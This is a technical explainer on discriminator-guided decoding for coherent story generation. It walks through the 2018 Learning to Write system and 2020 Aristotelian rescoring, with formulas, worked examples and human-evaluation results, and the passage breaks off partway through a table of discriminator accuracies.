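# Discriminator-guided decoding: using trained classifiers to make generated stories more coherent

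## Language models, discriminators and the kinds of coherence

Discriminator-guided decoding is a family of methods for improving a language model's text without retraining the model. A language model produces text one small piece at a time. These methods add a second model, the discriminator, which scores text for some quality, and use its scores to choose among drafts or to influence each next word. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, built an early system of this kind because long texts from the language models of the time were repetitive, generic and sometimes self-contradictory. Stories are demanding because they have to stay coherent over thousands of words. Newer models still have difficulty with this. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, asked a range of them for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and found that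 most contradict their own facts.

### From probabilities to text

The model that proposes the text is the base model. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them or more. Given the text so far, known as the prefix, the base model computes a number for every token in the vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the steps:

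P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt or opening, y is the continuation, and y₁ to yₙ are its tokens. At each step the model outputs the entire list of probabilities. A separate procedure, called decoding, picks one token from the list. Aboulalaâ (2026) uses this distinction in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* to argue against the common phrase "predict the next best word".

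Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares sampling to throwing a dart at random at a line of length one, divided into pieces whose lengths are the tokens' probabilities. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.45, it takes up 45% of the line, and the dart misses it more than half the time. Temperature changes the lengths of the pieces before the throw. A temperature below 1 makes the long pieces longer, and one above 1 makes the lengths more equal. Truncation removes the shortest pieces. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, while top-p or nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, often 90%.

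Temperature affects how many tokens top-p sampling allows. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) stopped the open model Llama-3.1-8B partway through a science-fiction story and counted the tokens that top-p sampling would allow next. There were 4 at temperature 1 and 51,845 at temperature 2.

Unlike greedy decoding, beam search keeps several partial texts at once. It extends each by one token in every possible way and keeps the few with the highest total probability, so a token that is second-best now can survive if it leads to a likelier sentence. Beam search suits translation, where the input largely determines the output. Aboulalaâ reports that developers had largely abandoned it for conversation and fiction by 2026.

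### Why likely text can be dull

The case against always choosing the most probable text dates from the GPT-2 period. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), GPT-2 Large continued a news item about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with 32 partial texts soon began repeating the name of a Mexican university. Plain sampling avoided the loop but produced nonsense about talking Bolivian cattle. The same experiments showed that the loop occurs because each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of the next one.

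Even if a model's probabilities were accurate, the likeliest text would be odd. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of decoding methods, use the example of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The single likeliest sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which would make anyone who saw it suspect a trick. The likeliest text is odd in the same way because human writers are regularly a little surprising. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, showed that the standard training objective, which rewards a model for giving high probability to real text, also makes models give too much probability to repeats and frequent words.

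Sampling from the full list has the opposite weakness of sometimes picking implausible tokens. If these tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, Aboulalaâ calculates that at least one is almost certain to appear over 500 tokens, and everything after it builds on the mistake.

Crude looping is now mostly a problem of particular models. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, still found it in open reasoning models under greedy decoding, especially small ones, but saw little in several models tuned to follow instructions. Dullness now takes the form of stories that resemble one another. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four current models using bare requests such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse", appeared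 in 88.3% of the stories. Word frequency in the training data does not explain this, since only 3.8% of the stories in the later training stages of one of the models, OLMo 3, contained any of the 11. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that the cause is the training that aligns models with human preferences, but they have not shown it. There is also little sign of an easy cure. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), models that were given all the earlier stories and told to be as different as possible still wrote stories far more alike than human ones. A discriminator for coherence would not solve this either, because a story can be coherent and still resemble many others.

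A text can avoid both loops and nonsense and still not be a story. Each token only has to be plausible after the prefix, and nothing in the decoding step checks whether a doctor who appears on page one ever reaches the patient. *RankGen* (Krishna, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives two causes. The prefix is always human text during training, but during generation it contains the model's own mistakes. The models of that time also relied heavily on the most recent words.

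Better sampling does not obviously help with this. Roush and colleagues disabled the end-of-text token to make ten open models write 16,000-token stories, then had another model score each stretch of text on a scale of 1 to 10. At temperature 1, scores started near 5 and fell to about 2.5 under every truncation rule tested. Some of that decline must come from forcing stories past their natural end, but the choice of rule hardly affected it.

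### Four kinds of coherence

Researchers use the word "coherence" for several things, and a method can improve one of them while leaving the rest alone. The definitions collected in *OpeNLGauge* (2025), a study of automatic text scoring, run from logical consistency to whether sentences "fit together" to whether a story "makes sense". Suppose a prompt asks for a story about a ferrywoman who must get a doctor across a river before dawn, and a model returns this:

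> Ilse had never learned to swim, so she knotted a rope around her waist before she rowed the doctor out. The doctor held her bag on her knees and talked about the feverish child on the far bank. Halfway across, the current swept away an oar. Ilse dived after it, swam back with it in her teeth and rowed on. They landed while it was still dark. The doctor thanked her, walked up from the landing and spent the morning choosing curtains.

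The linguist Tanya Reinhart called a text cohesive when each sentence picks up a person or an object from the one before and every pronoun has something to refer to. *CoheSentia* (Maimon and Tsarfaty, 2023) illustrates a lack of cohesion with "John hid Bill's car keys. It was drunk."

The story is also relevant, meaning that it stays faithful to its prompt by including the ferrywoman, the doctor, the river and the deadline. Relevance is separate enough from the other qualities to need its own scale. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on adapting models to individual tastes, uses one scale for whether a story makes sense and another for relevance, which runs from stories that use nothing from the prompt to stories that adopt its whole premise and never leave it.

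The story lacks factual consistency because Ilse cannot swim in the first sentence but swims in the fourth. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) calls this a continuity error, which it defines as a statement that the other statements in the story together imply is false. A wider definition in the same paper adds the reader's general knowledge to the premises. It covers an example from *Fabula Entropy Indexing* (Castricato, Frazier and colleagues, 2021), in which a short man hits his head on the top of a doorframe. No sentence in that example contradicts another, but a reader who knows how high doorframes are will notice the problem.

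Plot coherence fails too, because the sick child is the reason for the crossing and the curtains have nothing to do with her. Castricato and colleagues draw on reading research suggesting that people follow a story by tracking causes, goals and intentions. In another of their examples, a person needs a bath and so goes for a run. The word "so" joins the clauses grammatically, but needing a bath is not a reason to go for a run.

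The two failures can be repaired independently. If Ilse hauls herself back along the rope, the contradiction is gone, but the curtains are still in the story. Having the doctor hurry to the child resolves the plot but leaves Ilse swimming. The categories overlap slightly, and Ahuja and colleagues count a continuity error as one kind of plot hole, but a system that fixes one fault may leave the other in place.

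A single coherence rating combines cohesion, consistency and relevance, but not equally. Maimon and Tsarfaty had people mark the faults in 500 short GPT-3 stories sentence by sentence and then give each story an overall score. The number of cohesion faults correlated with that score at −0.81, consistency faults at −0.63 and relevance faults at −0.44. Cohesion faults were also the most common, which may explain part of the difference between the correlations. Even so, when a system's coherence rating goes up, smoother connections between sentences are a more likely explanation than a sounder plot, unless the raters answered a narrower question.

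### What a discriminator learns

A discriminator takes a context and a continuation and returns a number. Other names for it are classifier, scorer and reranker. The usual way to train one needs no definition of coherence, only pairs of examples: a real continuation by a human writer, and a negative example for the same context, which the discriminator should reject. In the version that Holtzman and colleagues used in 2018, training adjusts the discriminator to make this quantity as large as possible over many pairs:

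log σ( s(x, y_real) − s(x, y_neg) )

Here, s is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, so the discriminator learns to rank continuations rather than grade them on an absolute scale.

What a discriminator learns to reject depends on the negative examples it is trained on. A passage from an unrelated text is the easiest kind to make and often the easiest to spot, since a paragraph of tax advice in the middle of Ilse's crossing is clearly off topic. A passage from elsewhere in the same book is harder to spot, because the names and style match and only the place in the story is wrong. Machine-written continuations stay close to the context but contain the model's repetitions and stray inventions. Krishna and colleagues compared these last two kinds on books. A discriminator trained on machine-written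 negatives ranked the real continuation above a machine-written one 94.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for one trained on same-book passages. When the wrong answer was a same-book passage, the first discriminator was right 80.2% of the time and the second 99.1%.

Shuffling the sentences of a real passage produces another kind of negative example, one that keeps the content but destroys the order. This takes almost no effort and requires no human labels, so researchers have long used sentence order as a stand-in for coherence. Maimon and Tsarfaty warn that skill at this task need not match human judgement. In Ilse's story, for example, shuffled copies could teach a discriminator that "dived after it" belongs after the mention of the oar. They could not teach it to detect the story's contradiction, because the original and every copy describe the same woman as both able and unable to swim.

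To penalise contradictions, a discriminator needs negative examples that contain them. Ahuja and colleagues used a language model to create such stories. The model picks a fact from the first act and rewrites the story with that fact negated, and their method then joins the original first act to the rest of the rewritten story. They wanted to test plot-hole detectors, but the method would work equally well for producing hard negatives, which are negative examples that closely resemble good text.

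The base model's own probabilities are a poor substitute for a discriminator. Krishna and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL gave the real continuation a higher probability than a machine-written one in 26.5% of cases, while random guessing would score 50%.

### The scoring rule

Most of these methods combine the two models in some version of one formula, which Holtzman and colleagues set out in 2018:

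f(x, y) = log P(y | x) + λ₁s₁(x, y) + λ₂s₂(x, y) + …

As before, x is the context and y is the candidate continuation. P(y | x) is the candidate's probability under the base model, and the logarithm turns a product of many tiny numbers into a manageable sum. Each s is the score from one discriminator, so a system can have one for repetition and another for contradiction. Each λ is a weight, called the control strength, that sets how much that discriminator counts relative to the base model. When every λ is zero, the rule uses only the base model's probability.

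Changing the weight λ can change which ending is chosen. Suppose the base model gives the ending with the curtains a log probability of −40 and the ending where the doctor goes to the child's bedside −43, making the first about twenty times likelier. A discriminator gives the story a 0.1 chance of being coherent with the curtains ending and 0.8 with the bedside ending, and its scores are the logarithms of these, −2.3 and −0.2. At λ = 1 the totals are −42.3 and −43.2, so the curtains ending still ranks higher. At λ = 2 they are −44.6 and −43.4, so the bedside ending does. With a much larger weight, the base model's probabilities would hardly affect the choice, which is risky because the discriminator is only a trained approximation. Welleck and colleagues note in their 2024 survey that a search over enough candidates can find bad text that scores highly.

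### Reranking and steering

The system can apply the formula at different points in generation. The latest is after the base model has finished. The base model writes N complete texts, the discriminator scores each one, and the system keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. The system can also select passage by passage, generating several versions of the next few paragraphs, keeping the one that scores highest, and continuing from there.

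A decoder can also use the scores earlier, during beam search, to decide which partial texts to keep. Holtzman and colleagues tried an ordinary beam search and applied the discriminators only at the end, but the surviving candidates were too similar for the choice to matter. They then applied the full formula at every token of the search. Because the discriminators now had to score unfinished text, the researchers trained them on unfinished text as well. Krishna and colleagues instead scored the beam every 20 tokens.

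The earliest point is the single token. Before each draw, the system multiplies the base model's probability for a candidate token by the discriminator's estimate for the text that would result:

new P(token | prefix) ∝ P(token | prefix) × D(prefix + token)^λ

D is the estimated probability that a text with this beginning will have the desired quality, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to one. Taking logarithms recovers the scoring rule, applied one token at a time.

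Reranking means generating several candidates, scoring each and keeping the best. Steering means changing the probability of each next token during generation. Scoring whole texts or passages is plainly reranking. Beam search with discriminator scores is a borderline case, but it also counts as reranking because it discards candidates without changing the base model's probabilities.

Reranking can only pick from what the base model has proposed, so if Ilse swims in all twenty drafts, she swims in the best one too. But it needs only text from the base model, so it works with commercial models behind an interface. Steering can raise the probability of a continuation that would rarely have come up in twenty tries. However, it needs access to the next-token probabilities, which providers were increasingly withholding by the time of Welleck and colleagues' survey. Steering also makes the discriminator's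 task harder, because it has to score "Ilse dived" before the text shows whether she swims or pulls on the rope.

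## Learning to Write (2018): four discriminators inside beam search

The scoring rule comes from Learning to Write, a system Holtzman and colleagues built the year before GPT-2 appeared. Its base model was a recurrent neural network, which processes one word at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary of the preceding text. During training, corrections reached back only 35 words, so the network had little chance to learn how a detail in one paragraph bears on the next. The researchers left the network unchanged and trained four discriminators, one each to counter repetition, self-contradiction, drifting off topic and narrow vocabulary.

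"Learning to Write" used 980 million words of novels by unpublished authors from BookCorpus and 330 million words of hotel reviews from TripAdvisor. Each passage taken from these collections had ten sentences, with the first five as the context and the other five as the real continuation. Every system had to write five sentences, so the results apply to single paragraphs, a far easier test of coherence than a whole story.

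### Grice's maxims as training targets

The design borrows from Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975), in which he argued that people who talk to each other normally cooperate, and grouped the maxims they follow under four headings. Quantity means giving as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Quality means being truthful, and not saying what one believes to be false or lacks adequate evidence for. Relation has a single maxim, "Be relevant". Manner means avoiding obscurity and ambiguity, and being brief and orderly. Holtzman and colleagues paired repetition with Quantity, self-contradiction with Quality, relevance with Relation and word choice with Manner.

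Grice's maxims fit the discriminators only loosely. Quality concerns a speaker's beliefs and evidence, and a recurrent network writing a novel has neither in any obvious sense, so agreement with earlier sentences stands in for truth. Nothing under Manner calls for a varied vocabulary, which can even make a text more obscure. Grice also admitted that "Be relevant" conceals hard problems, including how speakers legitimately change the subject, as novelists do at scene breaks.

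*Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (2022) recounts that earlier attempts to program Grice's maxims directly had to deal with their vagueness and overlap. Dale, in *The Role of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, went further and argued that the maxims describe language after the fact and are misleading as instructions to a text generator. Holtzman and colleagues avoided part of the problem by not writing the maxims as rules. They used each maxim only to choose training examples, and the discriminator learned whatever separated the good examples from the bad, with the risk that this may be something much simpler than the maxim.

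Speakers also break the maxims on purpose. In one of Grice's examples, someone asks how a mutual friend is doing in his new bank job and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The prison remark seems uncalled for, so the listener looks for a reason behind it and may conclude that the friend is easily tempted. Fiction writers often break the maxims in this way too, but a discriminator that has learned to penalise irrelevance or repetition has no separate way to tell when a writer intends it.

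### The four discriminators

The base model has to be trained first because the repetition and lexical style discriminators learn from its mistakes. The instructions in Holtzman's published code for *Learning to Write* are to train the base model, generate continuations from it, and use the same continuations as negative examples for both discriminators.

**Repetition.** This discriminator takes only the continuation as input. It represents each word by a list of 300 numbers, called an embedding, in which words of similar meaning have similar lists. For the word at position i it computes the highest similarity to any of the k words before it:

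dᵢ = max over j from i−k to i−1 of cos( e(yⱼ), e(yᵢ) )

Here e(y) is a word's embedding and cos is cosine similarity. An exact repeat gives 1, and a near-synonym gives a little less. A small recurrent network turns the sequence of similarities into a score between 0 and 1. It receives only the similarities, not the words, and learns how much repetition is normal in human text. Holtzman and colleagues rejected the obvious alternative of forbidding any three-word sequence from occurring twice, because the base model could still paraphrase itself and a writer's deliberate repetitions would be impossible.

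**Entailment.** The entailment discriminator estimates the probabilities that one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The sentence "Ilse had never learned to swim", about the ferrywoman in the earlier example, entails "Ilse could not swim", contradicts "Ilse swam back with the oar" and is neutral towards "The doctor held her bag on her knees". The system uses the probability of "neutral" as the score, which penalises both contradictions and sentences that already follow from the text. A contradiction violates the maxim of Quality. A sentence that already follows violates the maxim of Quantity because it adds nothing, and the base model often produced such restatements.

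To score a continuation, the system compares its last complete sentence b with every earlier sentence a, in the context as well as the continuation, and keeps the worst result:

s(x, y) = min over a of log P(neutral | a, b)

The comparison runs only from earlier sentences to later ones, because the researchers did not want to discourage a later sentence that implies an earlier one while adding detail. For example, a story might say that a man hates broccoli and then call it the thing he hated most.

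The score changes only at the end of a sentence because the last few words can reverse the relation. "Ilse swam" looks like a contradiction until the sentence continues "only in her dreams". While a sentence is unfinished, the candidate keeps the score of its last complete sentence. The total does not include scores from earlier sentences, so a contradiction counts against a candidate only until the next sentence ends.

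This discriminator was trained on more than 940,000 sentence pairs from two public collections, SNLI and MultiNLI, rather than on negative examples from the base model. It classified 82% of the validation pairs correctly in one and 68% in the other. Because a sentence's score is the minimum across its pairings with earlier sentences, one wrongly flagged pair can lower it. If a classifier wrongly flagged 10% of harmless pairs, and its errors were independent, a sentence with nine predecessors would have a 61% chance of at least one false alarm. Comparing sentences in pairs also misses contradictions that depend on several of them. Suppose one sentence puts the only lantern in the boat and another sinks the boat with everything in it. A third sentence, in which the doctor lights the lantern on shore, contradicts the first two together but neither by itself. *Re3* (2022) later tested entailment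 models on much longer stories.

The relevance discriminator takes both the context and the continuation. It passes a set of filters over each text, three words at a time, and keeps only each filter's strongest response. This gives one list of numbers for each text. The discriminator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and takes a weighted sum, which is high when the same features are strong in both texts. The negative examples are human-written continuations drawn at random from elsewhere in the collection, so they are as well written as the right answer and differ mainly in subject. Because the discriminator discards the positions of the responses, reordering the sentences of a continuation would hardly change its score.

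**Lexical style.** The last discriminator is the simplest. It finds the largest value in each of the 300 embedding positions across all the words in the continuation, then returns a weighted sum of those values. Word order and repetition therefore don't affect the score. The discriminator learns which kinds of words human writers use and the base model underuses.

None of the four discriminators represents events, goals or causes. A paragraph in which a doctor forgets a sick child and shops for curtains could score well on all of them if it avoided repetition and contradiction and stayed near the topic. *Aristotelian rescoring* (2020) applied similar discriminators to plots before generating any prose.

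### Inside the search

The decoder keeps ten partial continuations at a time and repeats these steps for every word:

1. The base model proposes its ten likeliest next words for each partial continuation, which gives 100 candidates.
2. The system scores all 100 with the full formula, base model and discriminators together. It recomputes every discriminator's score from scratch, except that it updates the entailment score only for candidates that have just completed a sentence.
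3. It converts the 100 totals into probabilities at a temperature of 1.8 and draws ten candidates at random to carry forward.

The search ends when stopping at the current position could no longer beat the best finished continuation.

Ordinary beam search would keep the ten candidates with the highest totals. Drawing at random gives weaker candidates a chance, and the high temperature improves that chance. If two candidates' totals differ by 2, the stronger one is 7.4 times as likely to be picked in a single draw at temperature 1, but only 3 times as likely at 1.8. The researchers chose 1.8 by comparing the coherence of continuations on passages they had set aside for tuning.

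They wanted this variety because the final candidates from an ordinary beam search had been too similar for reranking to help. Ordinary beam search discards candidates based only on the base model's probability, so if the base model has started repeating itself, all ten remaining candidates may be repetitive. Scoring during the search can remove a repetitive branch while alternatives still exist. Holtzman and colleagues gave no figures for the problem, which concerns candidates from a single beam search. Ten independently sampled drafts would differ far more, so the finding does not count against best-of-N.

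The discriminators can only affect the choice among the base model's ten highest-ranked words, so a surprising word that a novelist might have used often never becomes a candidate.

### Learning the weights

The weights λ start out equal. The system then adjusts them on passages that played no part in training the discriminators. For each context it generates a continuation with the current weights, compares its total score with that of the real continuation, and reduces the squared difference:

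L = ( f(x, y_real) − f(x, y_gen) )²

Treating the generated text as fixed, the slope of this loss with respect to the weight of discriminator k is

∂L/∂λₖ = 2 × ( f(x, y_real) − f(x, y_gen) ) × ( sₖ(x, y_real) − sₖ(x, y_gen) )

Suppose the generated text's total score is 5 points higher than the real text's, which can easily happen because the search selects for high totals. Suppose also that the repetition discriminator scores the real text 2 points higher than the generated text, while the relevance discriminator scores it 1 point lower. The next training step then raises the repetition weight and lowers the relevance weight by half as much. Discriminators that score human text above the system's current output therefore gain influence. The system generates its next continuation with the new weights, so the comparison changes throughout training.

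This method balances the four scores without human ratings, but only indirectly. The loss reaches zero when the two totals are equal, so learning stops whether or not the generated paragraph is good.

### Results against the base model

For the human evaluation, Holtzman and colleagues took 100 test passages from each collection and hired three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to judge each passage. The workers read the context with two possible continuations, compared the continuations for repetition, contradiction, relevance and clarity on a scale from −2 to 2, and then chose the better one overall or called them equal. Each overall percentage is therefore based on 300 votes.

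On BookCorpus, raters preferred the full system to its base model in 47% of votes and the base model in 32%, and the rest were ties. The system's scores improved most on repetition (+0.48), followed by contradiction (+0.18), relevance (+0.12) and clarity (+0.11). Word counts also showed less repetition. On average, 73.8% of the words in a continuation by the system were distinct, compared with 59.0% for the base model and 73.3% for the novelists.

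One of the passages printed by Holtzman and colleagues shows both the improvement and its limits. Two characters have locked a pair of guards behind a door and are walking away down a corridor while the guards hammer on it. The base model continues with "a small table set into the center of the table". The full system's version describes an empty place that looks like a prison and adds, "There were no windows, no doors, no windows." This is better prose, and the repetition could pass for a stylistic choice. But the guards are still pounding on a door, and the passage later describes the place as one where no one had ever been before. The entailment discriminator did not prevent either contradiction.

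On TripAdvisor the system won by a similar margin, 47% to 34%, and improved on repetition (+0.23) and relevance (+0.19), but not on contradiction (−0.02) or clarity (−0.03).

The full system differed from the base model in more than its discriminators. The base model used ordinary beam search with five candidates, while the full system kept ten and drew them at random. The random draws could explain some of the extra variety in the full system's vocabulary. Holtzman and colleagues credited sampling for the varied vocabulary of SeqGAN, a rival system in the same tests.

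Their ablation helps to separate these causes. The researchers kept one discriminator, removed the other three and compared the result with the base model, whereas an ablation usually removes one component at a time. They did this only on the hotel reviews.

| Discriminators used | Better | Worse | Equal | Contradiction | Repetition | Clarity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 47% | 34% | 19% | −0.02 | +0.23 | −0.03 | +0.19 |
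| Repetition only | 50% | 27% | 23% | +0.30 | +0.63 | +0.42 | +0.37 |
| Lexical style only | 38% | 38% | 25% | +0.16 | +0.11 | +0.16 | +0.20 |
| Entailment only | 39% | 41% | 20% | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Relevance only | 36% | 42% | 22% | +0.09 | −0.19 | +0.06 | +0.10 |

Random draws alone do not seem to explain the system's success, since the versions with only the entailment or only the relevance discriminator did no better than the base model. The repetition discriminator explains much of it. By itself it won 50% to 27%, a wider margin than all four discriminators achieved together, and it had the best rating on every criterion. For hotel reviews, at least, the other three added nothing that the raters could detect and may have done harm.

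Each discriminator improved the quality it was meant to improve, as Holtzman and colleagues point out, but for entailment the improvement was only 0.02 on a scale from −2 to 2. The repetition discriminator, whose only information about meaning is the similarity of single words, raised the contradiction rating fifteen times as much, probably because raters who liked a paragraph better gave it higher marks for everything. The overall result for entailment alone was effectively a tie, 39% to 41%, a difference of about six votes.

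The researchers suspected that the entailment discriminator was weak for two reasons. Its training sentences were unlike the text it had to judge, and its score stayed fixed for a whole sentence, so it did little to guide the search from word to word. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test either.

### Why raters preferred the system to the novelists

Surprisingly, the raters preferred the system's paragraphs to the novelists' originals on BookCorpus, by 53% to 29%, but on TripAdvisor they preferred the human reviews by 57% to 25%.

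When the researchers read the BookCorpus texts, they found that the system usually continued in a straightforward way, while the real continuation was more surprising and referred to earlier parts of the book. These passages came from all through the novels, but the raters saw only five sentences of context, so a reference to an earlier chapter could look like a mistake. The TripAdvisor passages were the openings of reviews, so the raters saw everything the reviewer had written up to that point. This difference alone could explain much of why the human writers won on TripAdvisor and lost on BookCorpus. The novelists' continuations were also about 50% longer than the system's, averaging 65.9 words to 43.6, which is a disadvantage if raters are reading quickly.

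There are signs that many of the workers' judgments were unreliable. Holtzman and colleagues found it hard to get workers to spend much time on any one example. Even the base model lost to the novelists by only 52% to 41%, despite writing sentences like the one about the table in the center of the table. The TripAdvisor results are also hard to reconcile. The system beat the base model in a direct comparison, but did worse than the base model against human reviews, where the base model lost by 52% to 38%.

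Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, tested this kind of evaluation on 200 short stories by human writers and 200 by GPT-2. Workers who saw one story at a time gave both kinds similar marks. When they saw the two side by side, they rated GPT-2 lower for coherence, at 3.39 out of 5 compared with 3.83. Holtzman and colleagues had used the side-by-side format, so the lack of a human text for comparison cannot explain their result, but haste could still explain it. On average, 42% of the ratings that Karpinska and colleagues collected came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story and its four questions. Three English teachers doing the same task clearly distinguished human from machine text, even without seeing the stories side by side. They found coherence the hardest quality to judge in GPT-2's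 stories, because they kept trying to work out what the author could have meant.

Careful reading would not entirely solve the problem, because readers value different things. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) found that untrained evaluators mostly attended to fluency and other surface qualities. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) found the same division with much stronger models. It compared short literary passages by trained writers with passages by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the models worked from prompts alone, readers with training in creative writing strongly preferred the human passages for quality (an odds ratio of 0.13, where 1 means no preference), while general readers preferred the models' (1.82). But after the researchers had further trained ChatGPT on the complete works of the author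 it was imitating, the trained readers too preferred its passages, so they were not simply loyal to human authors.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report that lay judges often praised writing for its flow and clarity or for being "easier to follow", whereas experts wrote about narrative voice and the characters' inner lives. These reasons are close to what Holtzman and colleagues suspected in 2018. The 53% on BookCorpus is reasonable evidence that the system's paragraphs were easy to follow, but not that they were better fiction.

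*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) analysed 1,471 stories using the judgements of 101 readers. The human-written stories that experts favoured had lower scores for local coherence, measured as the similarity in meaning between neighbouring sentences. The relevance discriminator in *Learning to Write* rewards something close to that similarity, so giving it more weight could make a story easier to follow but less interesting to experts.

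## Aristotelian rescoring (2020): choosing better plots before writing

*Content Planning for Neural Story Generation with Aristotelian Rescoring* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2020) applied discriminators to a story's events, which the discriminators in *Learning to Write* had ignored. The discriminators guide the system as it writes a plot in a shorthand of verbs and numbered characters. A second model then turns the plot into a story without using discriminators.

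By 2020 language models could write fluent sentences, but the sentences often didn't form a coherent story. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' slides include an example written for a prompt about a new season on Earth. The narrator is in bed in the middle of a forest when the world stops. The family is gone, then partly back, then gone again, and the story never mentions a season.

The researchers based their solution on Aristotle's *Poetics*, which ranks the elements of a story: the choice and arrangement of events, then character, relevant content and diction. ("Relevant content" is their reading of a term that literally means "thought".) They trained discriminators for events, character and relevance, and left diction to the language model, which was already good at it. As with Grice's maxims in *Learning to Write*, they used the philosophy only to decide what kinds of training examples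 to make.

### From prompt to plot to story

The system splits the task into two steps:

P(y, z | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | z, x)

Here x is the prompt, z is the plot and y is the story, which is the only part the reader sees. Both steps use BART, a 2019 language model that generates one text from another. The researchers trained one copy to write plots from prompts and another to write stories from prompts and plots.

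Their training data was WritingPrompts, a collection of prompts and stories from a Reddit forum. It contains no plots, so the researchers extracted them from the stories automatically. One program found each verb and its arguments, meaning who did it, what they did it to and sometimes a further participant or place. Another worked out which words referred to the same person or thing and replaced many of them with a number. In one of the human stories, set in a burning desert, the narrator warns that the air will "fry your lungs, scorch your skin, and melt your hair". The narrator then adds that "we" learned this the hard way. The plot for these two sentences is:

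| Who or what acts | Verb | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| entity 2 | fry | your lungs |
| entity 2 | scorch | your skin |
| entity 2 | melt | your hair |
| entity 3 | found | that |

Entity 2 is the air, and entity 3 is the group of narrators. A plot in this form is much shorter than its story, so events that are paragraphs apart in the prose are close together in the plot, which makes it easier for a model to relate them.

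The shorthand also loses a lot of information. The extraction ignores forms of "be" and "have" and verbs such as "can" and "must", and it keeps at most three arguments for each verb. The desert story's narrators reveal that they are slaves, but the plot omits this because the sentence contains only ignored verbs. The extraction also drops negation, so "You can't sleep there" becomes "You / sleep". In an example from the published code, an undead soldier who cannot control his feet becomes one who controls them.

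This can hide factual inconsistencies. The ferrywoman Ilse, who "had never learned to swim", would probably appear in the plot as someone who learned to swim. Her later dive after the oar would then fit, and no discriminator given only the plot could detect the contradiction.

### Five kinds of spoiled plot

The researchers trained five discriminators, which they called rescorers, each to tell a human-written plot from a corrupted one. The rescorers differ mainly in how the researchers corrupted the plots. The researchers' examples all use a prompt about people telling a legend around a campfire while its hero sits among them.

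Three of the discriminators deal with events. To make negative examples for the first, the researchers shuffled whole sentences but left the events within each sentence unchanged. In the human-written plot, people feel the cold at their backs, face the fire and stare into it. In the negative example, a bearded old man draws close before anyone has felt the cold. Of the three kinds of shuffling, this comes closest to testing plot coherence, because some events normally cause others that happen much later. *DOC* (2022) used a model to order the events in an outline.

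Shuffling the events within a sentence, while keeping each verb with its arguments, gives a more local test. For example, a sentence in which people feel the cold and then face the fire becomes one in which they face the fire and then feel the cold. Few readers would mind the change, since both orders make sense, but the discriminator learns to reject the shuffled version.

The last kind of event shuffling moves only the verbs. In the human plot, someone "roamed the woods" and consumed something of the night. In the negative example, that person "consumed the woods" and roamed the night, and the wind "shimmered to blow with cold intention".

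The character discriminator takes a plot up to a randomly chosen entity and predicts which entity comes next. In the campfire plot, entity 0 has seen the light of a fire, and entity 2 is lying there surrounded by horses. The correct next character is entity 0. The negative example is entity 3, a new character who would appear too early, because the human-written plot introduces nobody new for another few sentences. A discriminator that learned this well might help keep a story from dropping its existing characters or continually adding new ones.

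For relevance, the researchers paired the prompt with a plot from a different story. For example, they paired the campfire prompt with a plot in which someone apologises and offers help, followed by coloured toys. *Learning to Write* had used random continuations similarly, but this task is harder because a prompt is less closely tied to its plot than one paragraph is to the next.

All of these negative examples come from human plots, although the system is meant to improve machine-written ones. In the overview *Controllable Text Generation for Open-Domain Creativity and Fairness* (2022), Peng, one of the system's developers, describes generated plots as usually repetitive, boring and contrary to common sense. A shuffled human plot has the same verbs as the original, so a discriminator cannot learn to recognise repetition from it.

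### Too easy or too hard

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues recognised that spoiled plots can be too easy or too hard to spot. If a very simple model can spot them, they probably contain some accidental giveaway, and a discriminator could learn that instead of anything about plots. A discriminator also learns nothing useful if the examples are so hard that every model fails.

They therefore tried three kinds of model on each task. The simplest counted runs of one to four words (n-grams) and fed the counts to a set of decision trees. The second was the type of network that *Learning to Write* had used for relevance, with information about word positions added because the original could hardly have detected a change of order. The third was RoBERTa-large, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score about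 50%.

| Discriminator | N-grams | Earlier network | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events, shuffled between sentences | 55.4 | 53.0 | 96.6 |
| Events, shuffled within sentences | 58.5 | 75.0 | 97.3 |
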